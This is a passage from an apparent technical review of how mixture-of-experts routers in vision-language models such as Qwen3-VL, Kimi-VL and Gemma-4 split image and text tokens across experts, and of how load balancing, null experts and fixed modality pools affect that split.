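The image peak is at the end of the scale, while the text peak is only a little above the middle, where images still account for 35 to 40% of an expert's selections. Qwen3-VL therefore has many nearly pure image experts, but its typical text-leaning expert is selected for both modalities, only somewhat more often for text.

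A month later, Ge and colleagues ran a larger sample of 600 pictures with questions through all three models. The sample produced 427,000 image tokens in Qwen3-VL. They used the balanced text share, which weights the two modalities equally.

| | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts in all layers | 6,144 | 1,664 | 3,840 |
| Balanced text share of 5% or less | 983 (16.0%) | 208 (12.5%) | 292 (7.6%) |
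| Balanced text share of 95% or more | 89 (1.4%) | 9 (0.5%) | 521 (13.6%) |
| Vision-exclusive experts | 727 (11.8%) | 144 (8.7%) | 123 (3.2%) |
| Image selections on the 16 busiest experts of a layer | 34% | 44% | 73% |

A vision-exclusive expert must have an above-uniform image load that is also more than ten times its text load. The second condition means a balanced text share below 1/11, or 9.1%. That limit is looser than 5%, but fewer experts qualify because of the first condition. At least 256 experts in Qwen3-VL therefore take almost no text but also less than an even share of the image tokens. They look like pure image experts on a map coloured by text share, although they handle little of the image traffic.

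The 727 vision-exclusive experts in Qwen3-VL receive 24.8% of all image-token selections, about twice their even share, but only 0.6% of text-token selections in the same prompts. The router does separate image tokens from text tokens, though three quarters of the image-token selections go to other experts.

Most of the experts that image tokens use most are shared with text rather than exclusive to images. Ge and colleagues took the 16 experts with the highest image load in each layer and classed them as dual-use unless they were vision-exclusive. In Qwen3-VL, 424 of these 768 experts are dual-use, and they carry 17.7% of the image load, slightly more than the 16.5% carried by the 344 exclusive ones. In Gemma-4, 396 of 480 are dual-use, and they receive 60% of all image selections, compared with 13% for the other 84.

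Gemma-4 also reverses the direction of the map, with more experts at the text end than at the image end. Its narrow image routing may account for much of this. The 16 busiest experts in a layer take 73% of the image selections, leaving 27% for the other 112. Those 112 have an average image load of 0.24% each, less than a third of the uniform 0.78%. Even if text used every expert equally, an expert with this average image load would have a balanced text share of 76%. Some of Gemma-4's 521 text experts may therefore be experts that image tokens rarely use, rather than ones that text tokens use especially often.

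### Why the counts disagree

Marsili and colleagues found 462 experts at the image end in Qwen3-VL, while Ge and colleagues found 983 in the same model. Both teams used a cutoff of 5% text and weighted images and text equally, but their inputs differed.

Marsili and colleagues took their text from text-only question sets, such as medical exams, school mathematics and legal problems, and their image patches from other datasets, including tissue slides, flowers and charts. Ge and colleagues built their multimodal set from pictures with accompanying questions. For questions like these, the router in Qwen3-VL makes only 0.6% of its selections from the vision-exclusive experts, compared with 1 to 4% for ordinary text. When the models are given ASCII art as text, their routers select such experts at roughly the uniform rate.

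These differences are large enough to move many experts across the 5% line. As a group, the 727 experts have a balanced text share of 0.6/(0.6 + 24.8), or 2.4%, on the question text. With ordinary text at the upper end of the range, the share becomes 4/(4 + 24.8), or 14%, which would move the group out of the lowest bin without any change to the model. The choice of images could also shift the counts.

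The definition matters even when the inputs stay the same:

| Image experts counted in Qwen3-VL | Rule | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 462 | Text share below 5%, equal numbers of tokens | Unrelated pictures and texts |
| 983 | Balanced text share of 5% or less | Pictures with questions |
| 727 | Image load above uniform and over ten times the text load | Pictures with questions |
| About 3,700 | Raw text share below 5% | Pictures with questions |

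The last row is the least useful of the four, because image tokens far outnumber text tokens in that sample.

Marsili and colleagues also tested image size as a possible cause. They repeated the measurement with images at their original widths, the average width and the maximum width, keeping the total number of patches fixed. Most experts stayed on the same side of the 50% line in all three models, so image size seems to matter less than the kind of image or text.

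The two teams also differ on Kimi-VL. Marsili and colleagues found mostly neutral experts and a distribution with close to a single peak, whereas Ge and colleagues count 208 experts at the image end. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because 87% of Kimi-VL's experts lie between the two ends even by Ge and colleagues' count. Marsili and colleagues suggest that Kimi-VL lacks specialists because it has only 64 experts per layer. Ge and colleagues' figures fit that explanation poorly, since vision-exclusive experts make up 8.7% of Kimi-VL's pool but only 3.2% of Gemma-4's, which has 128 per layer.

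### How many experts each modality uses

In Qwen3-VL, image tokens spread across more experts than text tokens do. *DecoMoE* (Tan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of each modality's routing weight that falls on its top 20% of experts and found that it was higher for text. The same experts also recurred across different inputs more often for text than for images.

Tan and colleagues speed up the model by removing the image tokens partway through the network, at about layer 28 of 48 on average, and keeping only some of the experts from there on. They ranked each layer's experts in advance by the routing weight that text gave them. On new inputs, the first 17 experts in this ranking received half of the routing weight on average, and the first 35 received 70%. For image tokens, Ge and colleagues found that it took the 32 busiest experts in each layer to cover half of all selections.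 The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Tan's measure routing weight in the later layers and Ge's count selections in all layers. But like the direct measurement, they suggest that text is concentrated in fewer experts than image tokens are.

Not all large vision-language models spread image tokens widely across their experts. Ge and colleagues report that the effective number of experts image tokens use in a layer is 55 of 64 (86%) in Kimi-VL and 96 of 128 (75%) in Qwen3-VL, but only 35 of 128 (27%) in Gemma-4. Load balancing strongly affects this breadth. Gemma-4 also uses far fewer tokens per image, but nobody has tested whether that contributes to its narrower routing.

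Marsili and colleagues compared the weights within each token's chosen set of experts to see how strongly the router favors some over others. In all three models, the gap in weight between the first and last chosen experts was larger for text than for images. Within each modality, the weights were distributed similarly for medical, mathematical and satellite material, so the gap depends more on modality than on subject.

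The routers still spread each text token's weight over several experts. In all three models, the top expert's average weight was at most 0.5, and the last chosen expert's was at least 0.05. LIMoE gave almost all of a text token's weight to a single expert, but it was trained with a local entropy loss that rewarded this. The balancing methods that Ge and colleagues list for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL do not target text specifically, so the smaller difference between text and image routing in those models probably comes from the data or the main training task.

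### Early, middle and late layers

A count over the whole model hides differences between its layers. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, traced specialisation through a model trained from scratch on images and text together. It has no vision encoder. Image patches enter through a single linear layer, and each token uses one of eight experts per layer. For a layer with $E$ experts, where $t_i$ is the text share of expert $i$, the specialisation score is

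$$S = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(1 - H(t_i)\big), \qquad H(t) = -t\log_2 t - (1-t)\log_2(1-t)$$

An expert that receives only one modality contributes 1, and one with an even mix contributes 0. The value drops quickly once an expert receives even a few tokens of the other modality. A text share of 5% gives 0.71, and a share of 62.5%, in the middle of Qwen3-VL's text peak, gives only 0.05.

The score was high in the early layers, fell towards the middle and rose again in the last layers, both for captioned pictures and for web documents that mix pictures with text. The first layer had the most experts devoted to a single modality.

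In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) study a model that turns any input into a single vector for search. It builds on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers, each with one always-on expert and 256 routed experts, and sends each token to eight of the routed experts. In the early layers, most of the active experts handled mainly vision or mainly text. This separation faded in later layers as all kinds of input increasingly went to the same small set of experts, then returned at the final layer.

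Studies disagree mainly about how many of the final layers separate image and text tokens again. *MoTE* provides slight evidence for a larger number, since one expert often received image tokens in the first layer and in the last five. Ge and colleagues measured a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.2 to 0.5 bits in every layer, so the separation may weaken in the middle layers but does not disappear there.

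The divergence and the specialisation score are closely related. If images and text count equally, the divergence of a layer can be written as

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \sum_{i=1}^{E} m_i\,\big(1 - H(t_i)\big)$$

where $m_i$ is the average of expert $i$'s image load and text load. Both measures average the same quantity over experts, but the score gives each expert one vote and the divergence weights experts by how much traffic they carry. A divergence of 0.2 bits is what a layer would have if all its experts had a 24:76 split between the modalities, and 0.5 bits corresponds to an 11:89 split.

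The weighting can change the result greatly. In a layer with four experts, two might each take 49% of the image selections and 49% of the text selections, while a third takes the remaining 2% of the image selections and the fourth takes the remaining 2% of the text selections. The specialisation score is 0.5, because half the experts are pure specialists. The divergence is only 0.02 bits, because almost every token goes to a shared expert.

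Shukor and colleagues trained with a balancing loss, which should keep the loads fairly even and the two measures close. The measures could differ much more in the deep layers of *MoEMB*, where tokens go to fewer experts. Part of the disagreement about the last layers may therefore come from how each team measured them.

The models also differ in ways that could shape the profile. In models without a vision encoder, the first layers receive patches that are little more than rearranged pixels, which should be easy to tell from words. This cannot fully explain the early separation, because *MoEMB* has a vision encoder and also separates the modalities early. Shukor and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold more abstract features, which images and text can share. Consistent with this, other research has found that the two modalities' internal vectors become more alike with depth.

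At the end of the network, the training task may matter more. Shukor and colleagues trained their model to predict the next word at each text position but nothing at image positions, so the two kinds of token might need different processing over several layers. *MoEMB* takes its output from one special token, and Cui and colleagues link the brief return of separation to how that output forms. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested its own by changing the task and measuring the profile again.

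### Input type and task

The available measurements show little sign that routers sort tokens by task, for instance by using different experts for counting objects and for reading signs. *MoTE* sends each token to one of four routed experts per layer, and also through an always-on MLP from the original model. Plots of its routing look clearly different for image and text tokens but much the same across benchmarks. The comparison is by eye, though, and the benchmarks all pose questions about images, so the inputs vary less than the task names suggest.

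Cui and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running ten categories of material through *MoEMB*, with 16 samples from each, and recording how often each of the 256 experts was used in every layer. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between pairs of these records. Two sets of inputs of the same type, such as photographs, were almost as close when their tasks differed as when they shared a task. Pairs with different input types were about three times as far apart. This distance is normally the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence; if it is here, the divergence would be about nine times as large.

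The result holds in every layer, but it partly reflects counting all tokens together. Image patches can make up most of a sequence that contains a picture, and they are the same whether the task is to classify the picture or to find a matching caption. A change of task may affect only the few instruction and output tokens, whose routing would barely change the total. Comparing those tokens separately would better test whether experts specialise by task.

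It is also uncertain when the split in *MoEMB* arose. Cui and colleagues write that it emerged while they adapted the model for search, but their best version kept the original Qwen3.5 router frozen, and training the router gave no better results. The adaptation changed the attention layers and the experts, and therefore the vectors that the router scores. But the router still scored them against the directions it had learned in its original training, so the split probably predates the adaptation.

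These routers separate different kinds of images as well as images from text. In *MoEMB*, photographs and videos use heavily overlapping sets of experts. Document pages use largely different ones, although they too enter the model as patches, and text uses different ones again. An expert that looks vision-exclusive on a set of holiday photographs may therefore receive few patches from a scanned contract. The counts for Qwen3-VL also come from different mixtures of images, each of which would pick out a somewhat different set of image experts. Marsili and colleagues included computer-generated charts and other pictures full of text, while Ge and colleagues used photographs with lettering such as street signs.

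## How load balancing shapes the split between image and text experts

Two main explanations have been given for why routers separate images from text without being explicitly trained to. One is that image and text tokens have different vectors, so they score highest for different experts. The other is load balancing, which pushes the router to use every expert. Image tokens usually outnumber text tokens, and the router can send the extra image tokens to experts that receive few text tokens.

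The vectors and the balancing could both contribute to the split. If the vectors alone cause it, the split should remain when researchers change the balancing. Ge and colleagues attribute most vision-exclusive experts to balancing.

### How balancing could create image experts

Suppose a layer has eight experts, each token uses one of them, and a batch contains 72 image tokens and eight text tokens. Without balancing, the router sends text to experts 1 and 2, and images to experts 1, 2 and 3. Perfect balance would give every expert ten tokens, so 50 tokens must move to the five idle experts. At least 42 of these must be image tokens, because the batch has only eight text tokens.

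| Routing | Experts 1 and 2, each | Expert 3 | Experts 4 to 8, each | Vision-exclusive experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 24 image, 4 text | 24 image | none | 1 |
| Balanced, only images move | 6 image, 4 text | 10 image | 10 image | 6 |
| Balanced, both spread out | 9 image, 1 text | 9 image, 1 text | 9 image, 1 text | 0 |

The auxiliary loss is the same for both balanced arrangements, so it does not favour the one with six image experts. The outcome depends on how far each kind of token's score for its current expert exceeds its scores for the others. Suppose an image token scores 0.35 for expert 1 and 0.30 for expert 4, while a text token scores 0.60 and 0.10. Adding a bias of 0.1 to both tokens' scores for expert 4 moves only the image token to that expert.

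Marsili and colleagues found that router weights drop more steeply for text, which fits this account. But their result covers only the experts the router had chosen, and the idle experts matter more here. The account also requires image and text vectors to differ in some way, because otherwise the same bias would move both kinds of token equally.

### Changing the strength of the loss

Wu and colleagues split each MLP in a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL into four experts, with two used per token, and fine-tuned the model separately with different load-balancing strengths. They then measured how unevenly the router distributed image tokens, text tokens and both combined across the experts, using the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the expert loads divided by their mean.

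If a fraction $a$ of the tokens are image tokens, the three values in a layer are related by

$$\mathrm{CV}^2 = a^2\,\mathrm{CV}_I^2 + (1-a)^2\,\mathrm{CV}_T^2 + 2a(1-a)\,\rho\,\mathrm{CV}_I\,\mathrm{CV}_T$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the image loads and the text loads. It is positive when both overload the same experts and negative when they overload different ones. In the test sample, $a$ was 0.80. Solving for $\rho$ gives the last column, which is approximate because the published values are averages over layers:

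| Strength of the auxiliary loss | CV, images | CV, text | CV, both | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.604 | 0.646 | 0.523 | 0.19 |
| 0.005 | 0.550 | 0.567 | 0.421 | −0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.547 | 0.593 | 0.375 | −0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.445 | 0.273 | −0.95 |

With weak balancing, images and text had slightly similar expert preferences. With strong balancing, their preferences were almost exactly opposite, and Wu and colleagues directly measured a correlation of −0.95 at the highest strength. Image tokens made up about 54% of the training data, so balancing can apparently send the two modalities to different experts even when their token counts are similar.

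When the researchers balanced images and text separately, most of the split disappeared. With the ordinary load-balancing loss, about 40% of the expert selections for images would have had to change to match the distribution for text. With separate losses, this fell to about 7%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 66.1% with separate losses and 65.8% with the ordinary loss, so these models performed about as well without most of the split.

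Load balancing made images and text favour opposite experts in the small models, but not in the large ones. In a sample of 64 requests, Wu and colleagues found that image and text loads differed greatly in Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3.5-35B, but the median correlation between them was close to zero (−0.08 and 0.11). Balancing may still have contributed to the split in these models.

### Switching off the bias in Kimi-VL

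Kimi-VL still uses its balancing bias after training, so researchers can switch it off without retraining the model. When Ge and colleagues set it to zero, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, and the share of image selections going to the eight busiest experts in a layer rose from 27% to 54%. Accuracy changed by no more than 5 points on any test, which is within the noise for 120 questions.

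Part of the drop follows from the definition of a vision-exclusive expert, which must receive more than an equal share of image selections (1/64, or 1.6%, in Kimi-VL). With the bias on, the 56 experts outside the busiest eight share 73% of image selections, an average of 1.3% each. With it off, they share 46%, or 0.8% each. An expert can therefore lose the label because it receives fewer image tokens, even if it still receives almost no text. The test shows that the bias keeps many image experts busy, but the count does not show that these experts would serve both modalities without the bias.

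The router and experts had also been trained with the bias in place. A model trained without any balancing might have more or fewer than 53 exclusive experts, or it might use only a handful of experts.

The same test is not possible in Qwen3-VL because an auxiliary loss changes the router's own weights during training. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared the two balancing methods in the same architecture and found that the auxiliary loss made the experts' router rows nearly three times as similar to one another, so results from one method may not carry over to the other.

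Ge and colleagues also compared how widely image tokens spread with how many experts were vision-exclusive:

| Model | Effective number of experts for image tokens | As a share of the layer | Image selections on the 16 busiest experts | Vision-exclusive experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 96 of 128 | 75% | 34% | 11.8% |
| Kimi-VL | 55 of 64 | 86% | 44% | 8.7% |
| Kimi-VL, bias off | 31 of 64 | 48% | 71% | 3.2% |
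| Gemma-4 | 35 of 128 | 27% | 73% | 3.2% |

They conclude that more balanced routing produces more exclusive experts. Comparing the models supports this only loosely. Relative to the size of its layers, Kimi-VL spreads image tokens more widely than Qwen3-VL but has a smaller share of exclusive experts. Gemma-4 routes images much more narrowly than Kimi-VL does with its bias removed, yet the two have the same share of exclusive experts. Comparing Kimi-VL with and without its bias gives stronger evidence because only the bias changes.

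### Training Qwen3-VL on text alone

If balancing pushes images onto experts that text leaves idle, it should push text onto those experts when the training data contains no images. Ge and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-VL on text dialogues for 1,200 steps, or about 20 million tokens. They trained the router directly and adjusted the experts through small add-on matrices. They then trained each model for 400 steps on captioned images to see whether any lost visual ability returned.

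The seven conditions differed only in routing. Three used the auxiliary loss at strengths of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. Two more used a strength of 0.01, but one froze the vision-exclusive experts and the other blocked text from reaching them during training. The last two replaced the loss with a balancing bias, updated in steps of 0.001 or 0.02.

Before this training, vision-exclusive experts received 2.7% of text selections. An even spread would give them 11.8%, their share of all experts. The vision scores below are averages of four tests with 40 questions each, covering imagined objects, fine visual differences, small details and text in images.

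| Condition | Text selections on vision-exclusive experts | Text loss | Vision score after text training | Vision score after captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 3.1% | 0.874 | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Loss, 0.01 | 3.6% | 0.874 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Loss, 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.876 | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Loss, 0.01, experts frozen | 3.6% | 0.874 | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Loss, 0.01, experts blocked | 2.9% | 0.876 | 84.4% | 81.3% |
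| Bias, 0.001 | 11.3% | 0.936 | 82.5% | 84.4% |
| Bias, 0.02 | 9.9% | 0.934 | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Captions only, no text training | – | – | – | 83.1% |

The auxiliary loss moved very little text onto the vision-exclusive experts, even at a strength of 0.1. The small increase was the same when those experts were frozen, so it came from changes in the router. The loss may have little effect because it only lightly penalises sending these experts so little text. If the vision-exclusive experts share 2.7% of text selections evenly and the other experts share the rest evenly, the balancing loss is only 8% above its minimum.

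The bias has a much stronger effect because it keeps rising by a fixed step as long as an expert is underused. It spread text almost evenly across the experts, but text loss was about 0.06 higher than in the other conditions, or roughly 6% higher perplexity. So the extra experts did not help with text in this short training run.

Because the bias also applied to image tokens, balancing on text alone raised the share of image-token selections that went to vision-exclusive experts from 27% to 59%. This is an extreme version of the toy example, in which raising the scores of experts that text avoids also sends more image tokens to them.

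The tests showed no large loss in vision performance in any of the seven conditions, but they were too small to detect modest damage. One question is worth 2.5 points on a single test, and the average over all 160 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. After caption training, six of the seven models scored within two questions of the caption-only model on every test. The seventh, which had the faster bias and kept it during caption training, correctly answered three fewer questions about text in images.

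The experiment shows that a balancing bias can override an existing split and that a short period of training without images does not erase the split. It provides weaker evidence about how the split first formed, because Qwen3-VL's original training was far longer and included images.

### What remains without balancing

Balancing is unlikely to be the whole cause of the split between image and text experts. Without its bias, Kimi-VL had 53 vision-exclusive experts, 40 of which were among the original 144. A random selection of 53 from all 1,664 experts would have included only about five of those 144. The router's own scores therefore favour some of the same experts for images with or without the bias, although those scores developed during balanced training.

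Image and text token vectors also differ in a way a router could use. Wu and colleagues plotted the vectors entering the router in a small model trained without a balancing loss, and images and text occupied different regions. They found a similar separation in Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3.5-35B. The plotting method, t-SNE, compresses vectors into two dimensions and can exaggerate gaps between groups, so the plots show that the vectors differ but not by how much.

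MoEMB's frozen router suggests that its experts were already split by modality before adaptation. Measurements by Wu and colleagues support this, showing that the base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, also routes images and text differently. In the base model, the typical gap between an expert's image load and text load is about 1.5 times the uniform load, slightly more than in Qwen3-VL. Cui and colleagues write that the experts specialised by modality during adaptation, which used no balancing loss, but the earlier split means that MoEMB may not be a direct counterexample to the balancing explanation.

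Qwen3.5 was probably trained with load balancing originally, though the evidence is indirect. Cui and colleagues call balancing losses standard in pre-training, and Keras' documentation page for its version of the architecture, *Qwen3_5MoeBackbone model*, lists a setting for the strength of an auxiliary balancing loss. MoEMB therefore shows that the split can persist without further balancing, but it doesn't show that the split can arise without any balancing.

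In versions of MoEMB with a trainable router, adding balancing losses during adaptation lowered the overall score from 69.5 to 66.6. More balancing can evidently disrupt a useful division of work that a model already has.

Both causes probably contribute to the split. Differences between image and text vectors tend to make the router send them to different experts, and balancing affects how many experts the images fill. Similarly, a threshold in LIMoE's losses set the number of text experts. A decisive test would be to train large models from scratch with several balancing strengths and compare their image and text loads, as Wu and colleagues did with small fine-tuned models.

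### Null experts

Ordinary routing gives every token the same number of experts, so image tokens take up most of the expert computation because they are more numerous. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) adds null experts, which return zero without computing anything, so the router can skip some of that computation.

The router has one extra row that gives each token a score for a null expert, and the model enters this score in the top-k selection many times. Suppose a token uses four slots, its best real experts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and its null score is 0.5. The token uses the first two real experts, and copies of the null expert fill the other two slots. If the null score were 1, the token would use no real experts. The model rescales the weights of the chosen real experts so that they sum to one, which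 keeps the null slots from shrinking the output.

The number of null copies sets the target for average computation. With $N$ real experts and a target fraction $\rho$ of slots for real experts, the model needs

$$M = N\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

copies. For 64 real experts and a target of one half, that is 64 copies. The usual auxiliary loss then balances all 128 slots, which pushes about half of all selections towards null experts. The loss does not specify which tokens should skip computation, so the router can give text more computation than images and still meet the target.

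In the most extreme setting, with 12 slots per token and a target of 17%, real experts filled 4% of the slots for image tokens but about 20% for text tokens. Text received at least 60% of the expert computation, although it made up about a quarter of the tokens. Without null experts, each modality's share of computation matched its share of tokens.

Within each modality, the router also sent background patches and predictable words to fewer real experts than informative ones. When the prompt asked for particular objects to be segmented, the model used most of its image computation on the relevant regions, but with a vague prompt it spread the computation more widely.

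Moderate use of null experts improved the models. Kilian and colleagues compared a model that always used four experts with one that used an average of four out of eight slots. After training on 209 billion tokens, the second model scored 87.2% on reading text in images and 71.9% on counting, compared with 85.9% and 69.8% for the first. Lowering the target share of slots filled by real experts continued to reduce training loss, but benchmark scores peaked at a target of about one half and fell below the ordinary model's at one quarter. The extreme difference between images and text therefore comes from a setting that skipped more experts than was most useful.

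An earlier variant used experts that returned their input unchanged instead of returning zero. Within a few hundred training steps, nearly all image tokens bypassed the real experts in some of these models, which relied on attention and the vision encoder for visual information. Kilian and colleagues could prevent this by training first without expert layers and then with null experts.

Null experts also seem to work less well when added to a model that has already been trained. Cui and colleagues added 256 of them per layer to the trained MoEMB and then trained it further. The model used an average of 2.9 real experts per token instead of eight, and its score fell from 70.3 to 67.2. Limiting every token to four experts, with no further training, lowered the score only to 69.8.

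## Letting the router separate the modalities compared with separating them by design

A designer can fix in advance which experts may process images and which may process text, instead of leaving the division to the router. Comparing the two approaches tests whether the learned division is good. If the fixed division works better, the learned routing lacks a useful separation, and if it works worse, some sharing between images and text was probably useful.

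Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning*, arrange the designs by how strongly a token's modality constrains its route. In a layer with eight experts, the main options could look like this:

| Design | Experts open to an image token | Role of modality |
|---|---|---|
| One router, one pool | 8 | none |
| One router per modality, one pool | 8 | decides which router scores the token |
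| Soft push | 8 | enters a training loss that favours separate groups |
| Disjoint pools plus open experts | 6 (2 for images, 4 for both) | rules out 2 experts |
| Disjoint pools | 4 | rules out 4 experts |

A second router adds less freedom than it might seem. Suppose each image token's vector is the sum of its content $c$ and a component $m$ that all image tokens have in common. A single router then computes

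$$W_r(c + m) = W_r c + W_r m$$

For a given expert, the last term changes the score by the same amount for every image token, so a single router can favour certain experts for images. Separate routers can also score the same content differently in the two modalities.

### Equal accuracy in LIMoE

Mustafa and colleagues compared three of these designs in the B/16 version of LIMoE, with 32 experts per layer. The last two columns show how often the model ranked the right match first on COCO.

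| Design | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy with ten examples per class | Picture for a caption | Caption for a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One router, one pool | 56.9% | 50.5% | 25.6% | 39.7% |
| One router per modality | 56.8% | 50.5% | 25.6% | 40.1% |
| 5 text experts, 27 image experts | 56.8% | 50.1% | 25.1% | 39.1% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run. Seven of the eight results for the alternatives fall within the range of those three runs, and the eighth is 0.3 points below that range.

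The disjoint pools trained more stably and did not need the entropy losses, because image patches could not take up places in the text experts. The run with one router per modality still used these losses, with the text threshold at log 4. Runs with a single router were erratic at that threshold, so separate routers may also help stability, but a single run is weak evidence.

The two designs were equally accurate, so images and text did not need to share experts in this model, but the learned groups need not have matched the imposed ones. At the joint router's threshold of log 9, text typically used about nine of the 32 experts. In similar models, images needed almost all of the experts, so the two groups very probably overlapped. The fixed design had five text experts and no overlap. LIMoE also processes a picture and its caption in separate passes, so shared experts may matter less there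 than in a model that answers questions about a picture.

Mustafa and colleagues caution that disjoint pools may not suit models with dozens of tasks and modalities. The designer would have to decide how many experts to give each task or modality and which of them to group together. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with one router and one pool for text, images, video and audio. Some of its experts serve all four, and the rest specialise strongly. Image and video understanding tasks use largely the same experts, so giving each modality its own pool would have separated tasks that the router grouped together.

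### Fixed pools in models trained from scratch

Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found in *MoMa* that giving each modality a fixed pool of experts helped with images but slightly hurt text. Their model generates images as well as text. It encodes each image as 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 and predicts them one at a time, so image tokens get a direct training signal.

In this model, each expert selects its own tokens. If there are four image experts, for example, each takes the quarter of the batch's image tokens that score highest for it. This balances the load without an extra loss term, but some tokens may be selected by several experts and others by none.

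Lin and colleagues compared a model with four text experts and four image experts to one with eight experts that could process either. They measured how much less training compute each model needed to reach the training loss of an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model with the same computation per token. They trained all the models on a trillion tokens.

| Expert layer | Overall saving | Text | Images |
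|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mixed experts | 3.0× | 3.0× | 2.8× |
| Four text, four image experts | 3.7× | 2.6× | 5.2× |

Most of the 3.7-fold saving comes from having experts at all, since the mixed pool already gives a threefold saving. In a smaller version, the fixed pools processed 17% fewer tokens per second than the ordinary model, and the mixed pool processed 9% fewer. If the larger models slowed down by the same proportions, the savings in training time would be about 3.1-fold for the fixed pools and 2.7-fold for the mixed pool.

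Images and text seem to need different numbers of experts. In the 435-million-parameter models, text loss kept falling with each doubling of the number of experts, but image loss improved little beyond two image experts. A layer with one image expert and one text expert came close to the image loss of a layer with eight mixed experts, but had much higher text loss. Dividing eight experts equally between images and text may therefore raise text loss more than image loss.

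The way experts choose tokens may also contribute. Fixed pools give each modality an average of one expert per token, but a mixed pool doesn't guarantee this, so text could receive more or less computation per token than images.

The training losses have a further weakness, because experts that choose from a whole batch can use information about later tokens. For tests on new data, Lin and colleagues trained small additional routers that judge each token without seeing later ones. Lower is better in the first three rows, which give perplexity:

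| Test | Ordinary model | Eight mixed experts | Four text, four image experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, given the picture (COCO) | 21.7 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Picture, given the caption (COCO) | 458.3 | 426.5 | 392.5 |
| Web documents with pictures | 44.6 | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| Text-only reasoning, accuracy | 52.4% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

The model predicted images better with fixed pools of experts and captions better with a mixed pool.

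Shukor and colleagues found that, across several model sizes, learned routing gave clearly lower loss than fixed routing on captioned pictures and on documents that mix pictures with text. This seems to contradict MoMa, but the learned router had eight experts, while the fixed design had one MLP for images and one for text. The learned model therefore had four times as many expert parameters, though both models used one expert per token and so needed similar computation.

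The fixed design also gave each modality a single MLP, so patches of sky and printed text had to share one. In MoMa, fixed pools had a lower overall loss than the mixed pool when both had eight experts. Shukor and colleagues' result therefore favours many experts with learned routing over a single expert per modality, but it does not show that a fixed division is harmful when the number of experts is equal.

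### Dividing models that started with text only

Developers commonly build vision-language models by adding a vision encoder to a trained language model. Two studies of such models differ on whether reserving experts for each modality helps.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MoIIE*, started from ordinary language models and copied the MLP in every second layer into four experts. Their design, MoIIE, reserves one expert for images and one for text and leaves two open to both. Each modality has its own router, which picks two of the three experts available to it. The average scores on 13 tests with images were:

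| Language model and training examples | No experts | One shared pool | Disjoint pools | MoIIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 2 million | 57.1 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| Phi-3-mini, 2.7 million | 58.8 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 60.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, 2 million | 59.4 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.6 |

MoIIE scored highest each time, but by less than one point. The shared pool scored at most 0.3 points above the model without experts, so learned routing helped little, possibly because the experts began as identical copies. A fixed rule gives image and text experts different tokens from the first step, while a shared router first has to make the experts differ. The comparison may therefore partly measure how quickly copied experts diverge.

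The routers in MoIIE still determined how much tokens used the open experts. In the first half of the network, tokens mainly used the expert reserved for their own modality. In the second half, they used the open experts more, and image and text tokens often used the same one. The early separation was only partial because each token used two experts and had only one reserved for it, so it had to use at least one open expert.

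Bo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*, found that both disjoint pools and the MoIIE design did worse than an unguided router. They started from language models that already had experts, including DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE with 64 routed experts per layer, and fine-tuned every version on the same images and text. The table gives the average relative change in score compared with the unguided router:

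| Experts for text / images / both | Open to text | DeepSeekMoE, image tasks | DeepSeekMoE, text tasks | OLMoE, image tasks | OLMoE, text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 / 32 / 0 | 32 | −3.9% | −26.2% | −6.1% | −34.1% |
| 24 / 24 / 16 | 40 | −2.6% | −20.7% | −4.2% | −23.4% |
| 16 / 16 / 32 | 48 | −1.5% | −13.1% | −3.0% | −14.7% |
| 32 / 16 / 16 | 48 | −1.9% | −9.6% | −1.8% | −18.7% |
| 48 / 16 / 0 | 48 | −1.8% | −14.5% | −2.0% | −16.2% |

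Scores on text tasks mostly fall further when text can reach fewer experts. All 64 experts had processed text before the model saw any images, so reserving half of them for images cuts text off from half of what they had learned. MoIIE's original version avoided this because each text expert began as a complete copy of the old MLP. Scores on image tasks also fell least when text kept 48 experts, including in the design that left only 16 for images.

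One test inflates the average losses. With 32 experts for each modality, DeepSeekMoE's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 10.5% to 2.5%, a relative loss of 76%. Without that test, its average loss on text tasks would be about 16% instead of 26%. That is still a large drop, but it comes from dividing a pool of experts already trained on text. Disjoint pools trained from scratch, as in LIMoE and MoMa, avoid this loss.

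### A soft push towards separate groups

A softer method lets the router send any token to any expert but adds a training loss that encourages separation. *SMAR* (2025) uses a loss that keeps the difference between the average routing of images and that of text within a chosen range. When Bo and colleagues tried three ranges, image-task scores changed by −1.3% to +0.6%. Text-task scores fell by 11 to 25% in DeepSeekMoE but by less than 5% in OLMoE.

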